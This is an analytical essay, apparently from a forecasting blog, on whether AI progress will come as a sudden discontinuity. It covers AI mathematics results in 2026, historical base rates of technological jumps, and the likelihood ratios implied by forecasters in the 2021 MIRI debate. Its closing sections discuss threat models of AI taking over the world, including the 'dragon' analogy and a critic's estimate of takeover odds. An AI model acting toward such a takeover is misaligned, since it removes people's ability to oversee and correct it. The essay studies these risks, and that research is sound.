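A discontinuity has to arrive in a single advance, but AI's 2026 results in mathematics came in a series. In mid-2025, AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. According to Fortune (2026), progress on unsolved mathematics compounded rapidly from then on. In July 2026, an Anthropic model helped disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939. OpenAI published solutions to ten more longstanding problems on 1 August and released results on 372 problems on 6 October. The series involved at least two companies and several models.

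The October release is the best candidate for a single advance. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that it covered 90 (18 percent) of the 500 open problems that an AI ranking rated most important. Historically, a little over 1 percent of the problems in Binder's top 300 were solved each year, so the release equaled about 15 years of progress if all 90 solutions were complete. OpenAI described 63 percent of its 372 results as full solutions. If the same share holds for the 90, the figure drops to about 10 years, which is the threshold for a moderate discontinuity.

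Even this probably overstates the leap, because publishing hundreds of results on one day makes progress look more sudden than it was. The model's predecessors could also already solve some open problems. A series of advances, each equal to a few years of progress and separated by weeks, would explain the same six months. Such a series is closer to very rapid progress in small steps than to a single jump like the invention of nuclear weapons.

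### Whether spending leapt

The cost of running the models suggests that the 2026 results in mathematics, unlike the launch of the Great Eastern, did not come simply from spending far more than anyone had before. A Forbes report reproduced on Slashdot gives $2,000 as the cost of the ten results in August. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the October results at $100 to $1,000 each. OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems to get 372 results, or about eleven problems per result. If failures cost as much as successes, each result cost about $1,100 to $11,000.

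For comparison, Binder uses one paper's worth of work, about 0.37 years of full-time research, as a rough lower bound for a human solution. At $100,000 a year, that is $37,000. So AI seems to have made solutions cheaper as well as more numerous. A leap in spending alone would have left the cost per solution unchanged or raised it.

A few famous problems received much more. Binder estimates that solving a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, cost $2.7 million. That is about 25,000 times the average for nine other problems. Binder leaves the cost of training the models out of all these figures because companies train them mainly for coding and other commercial work.

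The number of serious attempts did jump. One system spent about three hours on each of 4,000 open problems, which mathematicians had never had the time to do. The jump in solutions was therefore smaller when measured per attempt than when measured over time.

### A measure of AI or of mathematics

AI Impacts excludes a technology's first moves, and mathematical research by AI was close to being one. Leech and colleagues note that five years earlier, AI systems had struggled with simple primary school word problems. In October 2025 OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but other people had already solved them. If progress is measured by the number of important problems AI has solved, the past rate is close to zero, so almost any success looks like centuries of progress.

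Unsolved problems had also only recently become a practical target for AI developers. Earlier work had concentrated on school exercises and contests. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a benchmark made up entirely of unsolved problems, but such a benchmark is useful only once models have some chance of solving them.

A better measure of AI progress would be the difficulty of the mathematics it can do, which may have risen smoothly. Suppose a system's skill rises by 10 points a year, and 100 open problems each require between 70 and 80 points. The system solves none of them until its skill reaches 70, then solves them all within a year. The number of solutions jumps even though skill rises steadily. AI advanced from word problems to research in about five years, which is very fast, but it passed through contest problems on the way.

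Resolving open problems is a natural metric for mathematics itself, and one with a long history. By that metric, 2026 was a discontinuity because AI overtook mathematicians, but it does not follow that AI departed from its own trend. The first transatlantic telegraph cable was similarly a discontinuity in the speed of messages because it overtook ships, whatever the trend in cables had been.

If AI in general had jumped, progress in other fields should have accelerated at about the same time. *How much has discovery accelerated?* reports mixed evidence as of August 2026. The maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had disclosed 39 security flaws by 5 August, compared with 6 in all of 2025. At the 2025 rate, reaching that total would have taken about six years longer. For cURL, a tool for transferring data, the equivalent figure was three and a half years. But seven series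 on the efficiency of algorithms, including the speed of training a small language model, showed no clear acceleration. These data predate the largest mathematical releases, and AI companies may keep their own discoveries secret, so the data do not rule out a broader leap later in the year. They suggest AI's effects had been very uneven.

One reader of Sempere's essay argued that almost anything looks continuous in hindsight to someone with enough archives and metrics, and that a better test is whether other people had time to react. By that standard mathematics probably did jump, since Binder reports that most mathematicians were shocked and disoriented. The test is sensible for someone planning a response, but AI Impacts did not use it, so we cannot apply its frequency of discontinuities to events that count as jumps only by this test.

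### From one case to a rate

If mathematics in 2026 counts as a moderate discontinuity in AI, its effect on the expected rate of further jumps depends on how much AI has in common with other technologies.

If every technology has the same underlying rate, one more case barely changes the estimate of that rate. AI Impacts found 20 robust discontinuities of ten years or more, so a twenty-first would raise the estimated rate by 5 percent.

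If AI has its own unknown rate, Davidson's formula is a better guide. With a first-year chance of 1 in N, and after s jumps in n years, the chance in the next year is

(1 + s) ÷ (N + n)

The historical rate for large robust discontinuities is about 0.1 percent a year. Multiplying it by 20/14 to include the moderate ones gives about 0.14 percent, or N = 700. After 70 years without a jump, the chance would be 1 in 770 a year, or about 1.3 percent over the next decade. One jump in that time would double the yearly chance to 2 in 770 and the ten-year chance to about 2.6 percent.

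A single jump raises the expected rate much more in Sempere's two-stage model. If only a tenth of technologies are prone to jumps, one jump proves that AI is among them, and the expected rate rises about tenfold. The robust discontinuities provide little evidence of such a division. The 20 cases fell on 16 of the 38 trends, and four trends had more than one. Scattering them at random would produce about 15 or 16 trends with at least one and about four with more than one. Erdil and Sevilla likewise found no speedrunning record with two clear breaks in its trend, but only a few had even one, so repeats would have been rare anyway.

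Doubling the rate therefore seems a reasonable upper figure if the case counts. A forecaster who thinks there is a one in four chance that it does should raise the rate by a quarter, which takes the chance over a decade from 1.3 to about 1.6 percent. The increase for large jumps should be smaller still, since no single advance in mathematics came close to a century of progress.

The same case should count for much more in a forecast that AI will suddenly transform some other field. Of the three kinds of discovery with data for 2026, mathematics moved ahead by decades, finding security flaws by a few years at most, and improving algorithms by no clear amount. One ten-year leap in three fields is compatible with a true rate from about 1 to 91 percent. But the historical rate of 1 percent a decade is a poor starting point for fields where AI is just overtaking human experts.

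## How large the likelihood ratios should be

Forecasters who adjust the base rate for AI seldom say what likelihood ratio they used. If they give the probability they started from and the one they ended with, the ratio follows from those two figures:

implied ratio = [after ÷ (1 − after)] ÷ [before ÷ (1 − before)]

A forecaster who goes from 5 to 10 percent moves from odds of 1:19 to 1:9, which takes a likelihood ratio of 19 ÷ 9, or about 2.1. This ratio is close to the factor by which the probability rises when probabilities are low, but much larger than that factor when they are high. For example, going from 80 to 90 percent multiplies the probability by 1.125 but takes a likelihood ratio of 2.25.

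### Sempere's adjustment

Sempere published both figures. He started with a 10 percent chance that a technology will have a large robust discontinuity at some point, and raised it to 30 percent for AI:

(0.30 ÷ 0.70) ÷ (0.10 ÷ 0.90) ≈ 3.9

He also raised the yearly hazard for a jump-prone technology from 1 percent to about 2 percent. Under his two-stage formula, the two changes together raise the chance of a jump within ten years from just under 1 percent to 5.5 percent, a combined ratio of about 6.

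Sempere wrote that he based the adjustment on his experience as a forecaster rather than on a principled method, and that more thought might change the result substantially. The only specific reason he gave was that GPT-3 might have been a discontinuity, which now looks doubtful. The ratio also depends on rounding. Moving from his unrounded 8 percent to the same 30 percent implies a ratio of 4.9.

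### Staying at the base rate

AI Impacts stays at the base rate, which implies a ratio of about 1, but it said it would change its mind if it found a substantial discontinuity in recent AI on a metric people had already been trying to improve. It would count such a discovery as more than one extra case in the base rate. The discovery would also suggest that the many people who expect AI to jump are right, even if nobody has yet explained why. Some people had told AI Impacts that AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself several board games, was a discontinuity in the ability to play many games with one system, but AI Impacts had not checked.

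Mathematics in 2026 may be such a case, because mathematicians had been working on the same open problems for decades. If that series of releases counts as a discontinuity, the group's own reasoning implies a ratio somewhat above 1.

### Where the 5 percent came from

Much of the argument over AI jumps uses a starting probability of 5 percent, a figure from a 2021 debate between Christiano, Ngo and colleagues. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute first mentioned it, as an example of a probability of AGI arriving out of the blue that he would find puzzlingly low. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, then used it in a thought experiment about someone in 1800 who hears that a future bomb will be able to destroy a city and wonders whether it will also destroy the Earth.

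Shah asked the others to suppose that nuclear weapons were "the 1 technology out of 20" with some unusual property, such as a sudden jump in something people care about. Nobody in the debate had counted 20 technologies, but on that assumption he would have given the bomb about a 5 percent chance of destroying the Earth. He said he would also start from about 5 percent for AI.

Shah then saw nothing specific to AI that should move him far from that figure, so his ratio is also about 1. He compared this to the claim that a stranger, Alice, has a fake skeleton hidden in her home. Knowing only that she exists and has a home in the United States, one should give the claim a probability below 10 percent. Learning that she loves Halloween should raise the probability modestly, and learning that she runs a haunted house every year should raise it a lot. Shah thought he had not yet learned anything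 comparable about AI, although he would reconsider if general intelligence turned out to be different in kind from what neural networks do.

Sempere objected in the comments that his own rate for big discontinuities, 24 percent, was much higher than the 5 percent that kept coming up. Shah replied that 24 percent was reasonable for a big discontinuity at some point in a field's history, but that the debate was about a jump around the time AI first reached roughly human level. That jump would also have to be far larger than most of Sempere's cases, as if the first bomb able to destroy a city had also destroyed the planet. Shah added that people were already putting a lot of effort into AI, and that nobody could point to a likely cause of a jump.

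Going from 24 to 5 percent multiplies the odds by one sixth. Much of that reduction need not come from evidence about AI. If a jump is equally likely at any point in a technology's development, and the stretch around human level is a fifth of that development, the chance of a jump there is a fifth of 24 percent, or about 5 percent. This calculation does not yet allow for the jump's enormous size.

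Shah also went through Sempere's 12 big cases, warning that he knew very little about most of them. He accepted printing, and with less confidence rockets and aluminium, as discontinuities relevant to AI. He agreed that nuclear weapons had made a sudden leap with a huge impact. He set most of the others aside:

- Petroleum seemed to qualify only because people began to use much more of it, which happens whenever a better technology replaces a worse one. The relevant measure would be something like the ability to heat a home.
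- Few people had tried to speed up car production before Ford, so a leap there was unsurprising.
- Radar had improved quickly because of a great deal of wartime effort, as a gradualist would expect.

The four he accepted are 8 percent of Sempere's 50 technologies, the same as Sempere's own estimate for large robust discontinuities. The gap between 24 and 5 percent therefore overstates how much the two men disagreed about history.

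Grace's figures allow another rough check on Shah's 5 percent. For the suspicious trends her team studied, she put the chance of reaching a given level of performance through a large robust jump at 14 percent. If only 24 percent of technologies are suspicious in this way, and the others never jump, the chance for a technology chosen at random is 0.24 × 14 percent, or 3.4 percent. So Shah's figure, which he did not derive from data, is a fair guess for a large jump past one particular level, but it is probably too high for a jump as extreme as the one he described.

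### Greenblatt's estimates

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt estimated the chance of a sudden jump worth at least two years of AI progress, without stating a base rate. He gave about 10 percent for a jump before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20 percent for one at any point before extreme superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than people. He thinks people in AI safety tend to underrate this possibility. If the prior is Shah's 5 percent, Greenblatt's estimates imply likelihood ratios of 2.1 and 4.8.

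These ratios are probably too high, because Greenblatt's jump is much smaller than the ones in the historical count. He equates two years of progress with perhaps a 400-fold increase in effective compute, which is computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. At that pace, the ten-year threshold for a moderate discontinuity would be about a ten-trillion-fold increase. Two-year jumps should be more common than ten-year jumps. If the base rate for two-year jumps were 10 percent, Greenblatt's figures would imply ratios of only 1 and 2.25.

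His estimates for other events are very different. He gave about a 3 percent chance that a small team, with less computing power than 32 of Nvidia's H100 chips, would turn an unimpressive system into a superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group had built powerful AI. Moving from a prior of 5 percent to 3 percent takes a likelihood ratio of about 0.6. He said the 3 percent figure was not very stable, and that in a formal forecast he would go slightly higher in deference to people who find the scenario more likely.

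In *Ryan Greenblatt*, an August 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt expected about four or five years of AI progress in a single year once AI matched the best human researchers at AI research. This was his median, so he gave at least that much progress a probability of around 50 percent. Going from 5 to 50 percent would take a likelihood ratio of 19. But he was describing an acceleration made of many steps, and the historical count provides no base rate for that kind of event. A single forecaster can thus appear to use a ratio of 0.6 or 19, depending on which event one picks.

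### The implied ratios

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the best-known proponent of a sudden takeoff. He did not give a probability in this part of the debate, but Christiano and colleagues record a loose, second-hand estimate of his confidence. Bensinger imagines a critic who gives 25 percent to a world like the one Yudkowsky expects, and who thinks Yudkowsky sounds "like, 90% confident" of it. Christiano has given 10 to 20 percent to the kind of abrupt takeoff Yudkowsky imagines. He said he gave several other strange futures similar probabilities, and could hardly give all of them much more.

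| Forecaster | Event | Before | After | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Large discontinuity in AI around AGI | "Extremely low" | About the same | About 1 |
| Shah | Extreme jump around human level | 5% | About 5% | About 1 |
| Sempere | Large robust discontinuity in AI at some point | 10% | 30% | 3.9 |
| Sempere | The same in a given year, if AI is prone to jumps | 1% | 2% | 2.0 |
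| Greenblatt | Jump of two years or more before AI research is fully automated | 5%* | 10% | 2.1 |
| Greenblatt | Jump of two years or more before extreme superintelligence | 5%* | 20% | 4.8 |
| Christiano | Abrupt takeoff of the kind Yudkowsky imagines | 5%* | 10–20% | 2.1–4.8 |
| Yudkowsky, according to Bensinger's imagined critic | Sudden arrival of very powerful AI | 5%* | 90% | 171 |

\* Shah's figure, used here for comparison. The forecaster did not start from it.

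The events differ in size and timing, and some are not discontinuities, so the last column does not rank how strongly each person believes in a jump. The starred rows show only the likelihood ratio each forecaster would need if they started from Shah's prior.

Even so, the gap between ratios of 5 and 171 is too wide for differences in definition to explain easily. Bensinger's imagined critic, at 25 percent, is a useful intermediate case. Going from 5 to 25 percent takes a ratio of 6.3, and going from 25 to 90 percent takes another 27. Yudkowsky's actual position is closer to rejecting 5 percent as a starting point, and someone who does that does not need a ratio of 171.

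### Ratios from direct evidence

A few published updates suggest how far evidence from AI itself moves forecasters. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt raised his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 percent to just under 30, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. He did so after several new models in succession beat his expectations and he saw AI systems complete software projects that would take people months or years. His forecast is about timing rather than a sudden jump, but the evidence was unusually direct, and his update was still smaller than the one Sempere made from intuition.

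Greenblatt thinks the huge investment in AI is evidence of about 2 to 1 against a sudden takeoff by a small team. People who expected gradual progress had predicted such investment, while the sudden-takeoff view made almost no prediction about it. He noted that an update of this size makes little difference to someone already very confident of one. For example, a person at 90 percent would drop to 82 percent.

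A similar calculation uses AI revenue. Suppose that someone who expects a fast takeoff thinks AI will be earning between $10 million and $10 trillion a year when it begins, with equal probability for each of the six tenfold steps in that range. If revenue reaches $1 billion without a takeoff, two of the six steps have passed. On the fast view, the probability of this was 4 in 6. On the slow view, revenue should pass through all these levels, so the likelihood ratio of fast to slow takeoff is 2/3. At $100 billion it falls to 1/3.

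The weak point is the even spread over six steps. A proponent of fast takeoff may think that today's systems are not early versions of AGI, so the theory has no bearing on how much those systems earn. Gradualists answer that the proponent must still expect today's systems to stop short of transforming the economy, because otherwise the takeoff would already be slow. If the gradualists are right, the ratio eventually falls, but perhaps only when revenue is in the trillions.

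### How rare the feature must be

Most arguments for a jump rely on a feature of AI, such as the ease of copying software, rather than on new data. The likelihood ratio is then the feature's share among jumping technologies divided by its share among non-jumping ones, so a feature that is common among non-jumping technologies cannot have a high ratio. Even if every jumping technology has the feature, Sempere's ratio of 3.9 requires that at most about a quarter of non-jumping technologies have it, and a ratio of 171 requires that at most 1 in 171 do.

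The last condition is hard to meet. Suppose that 1 in 10 technologies that jumped relied on entirely new physics, as nuclear weapons did, and that 1 in 100 of those that never jumped did too. New physics would then have a likelihood ratio of 10. For the ratio to reach 171, fewer than 1 in 1,700 of the technologies that never jumped could have relied on new physics.

### Arguments with a common source

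Several arguments together might give a larger likelihood ratio than any of them could alone. Three independent arguments with a ratio of 3 each have a combined ratio of 27, which raises a probability of 5 percent to 59 percent. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if each argument would be just as informative to someone who had already heard the other two.

Suppose instead that all three depend on one claim, for instance that intelligence is a simple discovery. Say that the claim is true in 5 out of 8 cases where a technology jumps and in 1 out of 8 where it does not. An argument looks convincing 90 percent of the time if the claim is true and 10 percent of the time if it is false. For one argument the calculation is

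if there is a jump: (5/8 × 0.9) + (3/8 × 0.1) = 0.6

if there is no jump: (1/8 × 0.9) + (7/8 × 0.1) = 0.2

Each argument taken alone therefore has a ratio of 3. For all three to look convincing, the 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.9³ and 0.1³:

if there is a jump: (5/8 × 0.729) + (3/8 × 0.001) ≈ 0.456

if there is no jump: (1/8 × 0.729) + (7/8 × 0.001) ≈ 0.092

| Relation between the three arguments | Combined ratio | 5% becomes |
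|---|---|---|
| Independent | 27 | 59% |
| All depend on one uncertain claim | 5 | 21% |
| The same argument in different words | 3 | 14% |

A hundred more arguments of the same kind would not help, because they could at most establish that the claim is true, and the claim itself has a likelihood ratio of only 5.

Arguments about AI overlap a good deal. AI Impacts lists eleven reasons to expect a jump, but says that one is a more specific version of another, one is a variant of another, and two about the evolution of the human brain are close enough to assess together. That leaves eight at most. If each argument had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, eleven independent arguments would have a combined ratio of 86 and raise the probability of a jump from 5 percent to 82 percent. Eight would have a combined ratio of 26 and raise it to 57 percent. Even 57 percent is too high if the remaining eight overlap,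 as some probably do. For example, the argument that AI systems are inexpensive to copy works only if something else has already produced a jump.

### The chance that an argument is mistaken

A forecaster should also allow for the possibility that an argument is simply wrong. Suppose that, after thinking an argument over, someone still sees a 20 percent chance that it is worthless and should leave the prior unchanged. The final probability is then a weighted average:

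final probability = 0.8 × (probability if the argument is sound) + 0.2 × (prior)

| Ratio if the argument is sound | 5% becomes, if it is certainly sound | 5% becomes, with a 20% chance that it is worthless | Effective ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 12% | 2.6 |
| 27 | 59% | 48% | 18 |
| 171 | 90% | 73% | 51 |
| Unlimited (the argument is a proof) | 100% | 81% | 81 |

Doubt about whether an argument is sound limits how far a strong argument can raise a probability, but it makes little difference to a weak one. An argument with a 20 percent chance of being worthless can raise a probability of 5 percent to at most 81 percent, even if it would be conclusive when sound. To reach 90 percent on one argument, a forecaster must be about 90 percent sure that it is sound and treat it as practically a proof if it is. A second argument could raise the probability further, but only if it would still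 hold if the first failed.

The same doubt raises very low estimates. Shah said that his reasons for expecting AI to progress smoothly would put him "way lower than 5%" if he ignored the chance that he was wrong and the general difficulty of prediction. For example, suppose that someone's reasoning puts the chance of a jump at 1 percent, but there is a one in five chance that the reasoning is flawed, in which case the probability should be 20 percent. The overall probability is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 20, or 4.8 percent, and more than four fifths of it comes from the possibility of error. A forecaster in this position would gain little by refining the 1 percent, and more by estimating how likely the reasoning is to be wrong and how probable a jump would be if it were.

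### Too few cases to check

In principle, history could test these ratios. Christiano suggested in the debate that the two sides compare their predictions as AI develops, since he expected progress to become less jumpy as the field grew. But each year without a large jump provides little evidence. Such a year has a probability of 98 percent at Sempere's adjusted hazard of 2 percent, and 99.9 percent at the historical rate of 0.1 percent. The ratio between them is 0.98, so it would take about 36 such years to halve the odds of the higher rate. An actual jump would be far more informative, but there may not be one before the jump that people are worried about.

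The other test is to sort past technologies by feature. The published count does not sort them by the features in dispute, so most of the ratios people use are guesses.

Even a feature that sorted the trends perfectly would leave the likelihood ratio very uncertain. If all 12 trends with a large robust discontinuity had the feature and none of the other 26 did, the ratio in the sample would be infinite. But zero in 26 is compatible with a true share of up to about 13 percent, so the true ratio could be as low as about 7. Researchers would also have to name the feature in advance, because if they tried a hundred features, they would expect about five to pass the usual test of statistical significance by luck.

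## Why fast-takeoff proponents set the historical record aside

Many people who expect a fast takeoff do not start from the historical rate and raise it for AI. They give it almost no weight at all. Yudkowsky and Bensinger, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defended this approach in the 2021 debate with Christiano, Shah and others. Their argument has roughly four steps:

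1. The frequency of an event in past cases is informative about a new case only if something common to all of them produces the event.
2. The power of the first general AI depends on how intelligence works, and the history of ships and telescopes contains no information about that.
3. We know of one general intelligence, the human kind, and it transformed the world.
4. A forecaster should therefore reason from humans and from what is known about intelligence, and leave the record of technology in general out of the calculation.

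Bensinger accepted that leaps are rare. He compared history to a well-designed video game, in which players advance gradually and no level makes anyone invincible to players one level below. He thought both sides would agree on this, and also that it is absurd to expect a coffee company to take over the world. But he did not think it absurd to expect this of a general intelligence, because humans are general intelligences and have already taken over the world.

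### The bomb and the bookstore

Shah's thought experiment about a future bomb was a reply to one of Bensinger's, in which an alien tells someone in 1800 that entirely new physics will make city-destroying bombs possible. The question is again whether the first one will destroy the Earth, for instance by igniting the atmosphere. No earlier invention had done anything like that, but Bensinger thought this record almost irrelevant, because the bomb's power depends on the new physics. He thought a little physics, even if uncertain, would be more useful than a long list of inventions with modest effects. He granted that someone in 1800 might have had reason to suspect the Earth would survive, but not to be confident of it. Manhattan Project physicists later used calculations to answer the question of whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

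The example assumes much of what gradualists dispute. The alien has revealed that the bomb uses unfamiliar physics and is vastly more powerful than gunpowder, but nobody has comparable information about AGI. Without the alien's message, a person in 1800 would have been right to expect the next explosive to resemble the last one.

Bensinger's other illustration is a shopper in a bookstore who worries that it may not have the book she wants, because most stores don't sell books. Suppose that 1 store in 100 is a bookstore and that half of all bookstores stock the book. A store chosen at random has a 0.5 percent chance of having it, but a bookstore has a 50 percent chance. If only 1 store in 1,000 were a bookstore, the first figure would fall to 0.05 percent and the second would not change:

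chance of the book, given a bookstore and that bookstores are rare = chance of the book, given a bookstore

The reasoning is correct, but the shopper knows how many bookstores stock the book, and AI forecasters have no equivalent information. We have only one case of general intelligence. Laplace's rule gives a 2 in 3 chance of success after one success in one trial, but a single success is compatible with any true rate above about 2.5 percent. A forecaster who discards the record of technology is therefore free to choose almost any probability.

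Yudkowsky thought that natural selection, humans and AGI obviously belong together. But he conceded that they differ too much from one another, and that the data are too scarce, for a legitimate outside view, which is a forecast based on similar past cases rather than on the details of the new one.

### Whether technologies share a cause

An outside view, which forecasts from the outcomes of similar past cases, works well for homework. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, as they usually had in the past. Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, compares this kind of forecasting to drawing balls from a barrel, where earlier draws help predict the next one because they all come from the same barrel. He would trust the method only when the new case resembles the old ones about as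 much as the old ones resemble one another.

Yudkowsky applied the same test to growth curves in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Some activities bring steady returns on extra investment and others bring rapidly shrinking ones, but most behave regularly over time. He inferred that each curve reflects the mechanism behind it rather than a random draw, so one can't predict AI's curve by counting how often each shape has occurred.

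The test weakens the historical count less than it first appears to. AI Impacts studied pyramids, telegraph cables, cotton gins and superconductors, which have very little in common, and AI may be no more different from them than they are from one another. But product features jumped much more often than product performance did, so the technologies do not all share one rate.

Shah thought that a pattern can be useful even if nobody knows its cause. If new discoveries in a great many fields very rarely have a large immediate effect, Shah preferred to conclude that some unknown feature of discovery makes such effects rare and will probably do so again, rather than that every field is different and the pattern has no bearing on the next one. Bensinger accepted this as a valid form of argument, but doubted that it was strong enough to show that a sudden AGI is nearly impossible.

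Shah's example of Alice and the hidden skeleton makes the same point. If someone asked Shah why he doubts that Alice has a fake skeleton at home, he could only mention other people who don't have one. That answer would not address Alice's situation, and learning about her would certainly be a better use of his time than studying her neighbours. But until he learns something relevant, the low probability is still correct.

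Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who took part in the debate, listed three ways in which the history of technology might inform a forecast about AI:

- The fields themselves may be similar. Ngo found Bensinger's case against this fairly compelling, though he thought there might be deep similarities that nobody understands yet, for instance in the statistics that govern them.
- The same kind of people do the work. If great leaps of insight are rare, then AGI is more likely to arrive by a path that does not need one.
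- The same kind of people make the forecasts. If they usually exaggerate the difference between old and new technologies, they may be doing so with AGI.

Bensinger replied that none of this would have helped the person in 1800. Knowing that great insights are rare might help predict how people will reach a nuclear bomb, but not how powerful the bomb will be. He also thought correcting for a tendency to exaggerate would matter much less than doing even rough physics.

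The reply is good on how powerful the first AGI will be, but weaker on whether AGI will arrive suddenly, which depends partly on how researchers work. Most of Christiano's reasons for expecting gradual progress concern how researchers work. He argues that valuable things usually take a lot of work and that valuable goals attract many workers. Both reasons apply to AI for as long as people do the research.

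A reader of the debate expressed the disagreement mathematically. For a broad class of random processes, one can split any change into three parts:

change = steady trend + many small random steps + occasional large jumps

A long record gives a good estimate of the trend and the small steps, which behave in much the same way in many fields. Large jumps differ from field to field, and their size is hard to estimate from a record that contains few or none. In the reader's account, gradualists think the large jumps hardly affect when AGI will arrive, and their opponents think the same of the small steps. Both could matter. AI Impacts tried to measure the large jumps by counting them, but its count combines jumps from many technologies, and the two sides dispute whether that is legitimate.

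### Predicting the uneventful years

Christiano objected that any method of forecasting has to work for ordinary technologies too. Batteries, solar panels, robots and microscopes improve unremarkably in most years. Someone who gave each of 50 technologies a 10 percent chance of a large leap every year would expect five leaps a year, and would be wrong almost every year. Dull years in batteries do not surprise Yudkowsky, so he must be using something like a base rate for them. He therefore needs a reason to treat AGI differently that does not also apply to batteries.

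Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had the same difficulty when he compared sudden AGI with startups. If he gave sudden AGI more than a 5 percent chance because it depends on unknown facts about intelligence, he did not see how to avoid giving more than 5 percent to countless companies whose plans depend on unknown facts about the physical world. The investor Peter Thiel had backed many such companies, and Karnofsky did not think any had come close to its original vision, though some had made money by doing something far less exciting.

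Bensinger's coffee company example suggests one answer, which is that intelligence, unlike coffee, has transformed the world before. But then almost the whole argument depends on the human case.

Yudkowsky also tried to show that gradualist reasoning fails in practice. He said Steve Jobs could not find anyone 90 percent as good as himself to take over Apple, despite a wide search and almost unlimited money. Since billions of people have nearly the same brain design, a gradualist should have expected Jobs to have many near equals. Yudkowsky expected far fewer AGI projects than people, and therefore a larger gap between the best project and the next.

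Carl Shulman, another researcher in the debate, answered that ordinary statistics predict such gaps, because people who are exceptional in several ways at once are extremely rare. If 1 person in 100 is good enough on each trait, and the traits are independent, a world of 8 billion people contains 8,000 who are good enough on three traits and probably one or none who are good enough on five. Shulman thought similar data on companies and inventions would put the leader in an advanced technology a few months to a few years ahead of its followers. A lead like that could matter a great deal, but it would be smaller than a ten-year discontinuity.

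### Scaled-up AI or something new

Shah and Bensinger came closest to agreement on what would settle their dispute. Shah would not expect anything special when ordinary bombs first became big enough to destroy a football stadium, because they would just be larger than earlier bombs. Nuclear weapons were different because they used new physics. The historical rate is a reasonable starting point if AGI is present-day AI on a larger scale, like the larger ordinary bomb, but it is much less useful if AGI works in some fundamentally different way. Shah guessed that AGI would not involve anything like new physics, especially if it came soon.

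Bensinger preferred to compare AGI to humans, who can do biochemistry and particle physics even though neither existed in the environment where they evolved. He accepted that AGI might be a bigger version of current systems, or the last in a long series of slightly less general systems. But he thought only facts about computer science and human thought could show this, not facts about the first steam engine.

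Nate Soares, also of MIRI, described the difference using the Wright brothers' aeroplane. Yudkowsky thinks important insights are still missing and AI's equivalent of the first flight has yet to happen. Christiano thinks it happened with AlexNet in 2012, and that AI is now in a long period of improvement like the one that turned aeroplanes into useful transport.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who in 2025 still thought a sudden takeoff was likely, gave much the same reason. He does not expect large language models to lead to superintelligence, but he estimated that more than 95 percent of people working on AI safety and governance think of these models as being on a smooth path to it. He said many of them would agree, if asked directly, that AI methods might change in important ways before then, but that they answer every other question as if no such change will come.

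Greenblatt replied that his gradualism did not depend much on language models. He gave them a 65 percent chance of being the main route to fully automated AI research if AGI arrives before 2035, and perhaps a 30 percent chance of leading to superintelligence basically by growing larger. He expected fairly gradual progress from other methods too, because computing power is likely to be a main driver and a poor version of a technology usually comes before a good one. Christiano's argument about crowded fields also applies to any successor to deep learning.

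The crux therefore matters less to some gradualists than to Shah. Its importance depends on how likely a jump would be under each answer. Suppose that someone gives scaled-up AI a 65 percent chance of being the route to AGI, with a 2 percent chance of a jump on that route, and gives new methods the other 35 percent, with a 20 percent chance of a jump:

overall chance of a jump = (0.65 × 2%) + (0.35 × 20%) = 8.3%

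More than four fifths of the total comes from the new methods, even though this person thinks them the less likely route.

Events since 2021 favour the view that present-day AI can become much more capable. Bensinger had suggested thinking about the year when AI first becomes competitive with people at reasoning in the hard sciences. In mathematics, that year was probably 2026, and the systems that reached that level were successors of the language models he and Shah were arguing about. Mathematics changed abruptly, but the systems did not suddenly become able to do everything else. Byrnes could still answer that superintelligence requires something these systems lack.

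Another reader of the debate suggested why the first nuclear weapons changed the world at once while the first steam engines did not. Physicists had the theory of nuclear energy before anyone built a bomb, so they could calculate how much energy to expect. Thomas Savery built his steam engine in 1698, 126 years before Sadi Carnot worked out the most efficient cycle an engine could follow, so the first engines were very wasteful and improved by trial and error. The contrast is useful even though the reader exaggerated how close the first bombs came to the physical limit. The one dropped on Hiroshima split less than 2 percent of its uranium.

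By that comparison, current AI looks more like the steam engine. *The Problem* (2025), MIRI's introduction to its case that AI threatens human extinction, stresses that developers grow AI systems rather than design them, and can predict little about what the next generation will be able to do. Trial and error favours gradual improvement, though poor predictions also make surprises possible.

### How quickly machines overtake people

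MIRI does use history when it argues that AI will not stop at the human level. It cites a pattern in which computers generally come to do a mental task far better and faster than humans once people automate it. In Go, AI went within a year from never having beaten any professional in a match to never losing to the strongest. AlphaGo Zero, a later DeepMind program, started with no knowledge of the game and far surpassed every human player after three days of training.

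This is a base rate too, with automated tasks as the reference class. A commenter on *The Problem* objected that Go is unusual, and that AI did not rapidly outstrip people in chess, mathematics, essay writing, programming or recognising dogs in pictures. Even in Go, AI outstripped people rapidly only if one counts from when programs first beat professionals, since weaker programs had existed for years. Someone defending the article conceded that it exaggerated, and suggested writing instead that people usually can no longer compete within a handful of years after a machine becomes competitive with professionals.

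The critic thought the argument that AI will take over would be much more complicated if AI systems about as good as people existed for several years before vastly better ones. Those systems could help with safety research, and everyone would have time to react. The critic estimated that a three-year gap would cut the chance of a takeover to about a third.

Another participant argued that gradual progress would not solve the problem, comparing AI to a dragon that a city raises and that will one day be strong enough to burn the city down. Whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to mature, what the city learns from the harmless young dragon has to work on the dangerous adult the first time. The critic agreed that this involves some risk, but saw no reason why the lessons should usually fail to carry over. For people who accept the dragon argument, concern about AI depends less on a sudden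 jump, so the historical rate of discontinuities has little effect on how worried they are.

### The evidence from human evolution

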